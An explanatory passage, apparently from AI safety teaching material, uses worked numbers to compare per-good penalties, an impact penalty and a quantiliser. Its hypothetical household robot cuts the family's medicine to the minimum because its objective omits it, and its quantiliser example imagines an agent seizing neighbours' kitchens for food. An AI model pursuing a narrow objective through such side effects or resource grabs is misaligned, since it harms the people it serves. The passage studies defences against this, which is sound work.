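Most of these methods do little about imbalance on their own. Take the agent that can make up to 100 units of goods A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If it also loses 0.01 times the square of the total, it makes 30 of A and none of B. The penalty limits how much it makes, but A is still the better use of every unit. If it instead loses 0.01 times the square of each amount separately, it makes 30 of A and 20 of B. A separate rising penalty on each good has the same effect as diminishing returns, and has the further benefit of leaving half the agent's material unused.

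An impact penalty has the clearest advantage over plain mixing when the designers have left something out of the objectives. In the household with 90 units to spend, the robot maximised ln a + ln b, where a is food and b is heating, and cut medicine from 20 units to the minimum of 1. Suppose the robot now loses λ points for each unit it moves food, heating or medicine away from the starting level of 20.

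| λ | Food | Heating | Medicine | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 1 | 7.59 |
| 0.03 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 | 10.01 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.99 |

At a penalty of 0.03, the robot spends most of the idle money and leaves spending on medicine unchanged, which brings the owners close to the best possible value of 10.20. Moving a unit from medicine to food incurs twice the penalty of spending an idle one, because it changes two amounts. The designers only had to count what the household spends on medicine, without having to say what medicine is worth, as a third objective would have required. But below about 0.014 the robot still cuts medicine, and above 0.05 it does nothing. A penalty also wouldn't protect anything that the spending figures don't show, such as the quality of the medicine.

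A 10% quantiliser could protect the household even if its objective left out medicine. If only one family budget in 1,000 cuts medicine to the minimum, the quantiliser does so at most one time in 100. It would also rarely take extreme steps to gain resources. If one family in a million would seize the neighbours' kitchens to get more food, the quantiliser would try it at most once in 100,000 times, even if that plan had the highest score. But it can only choose among budgets that families already use, so it would never find a much better one that nobody had thought of.
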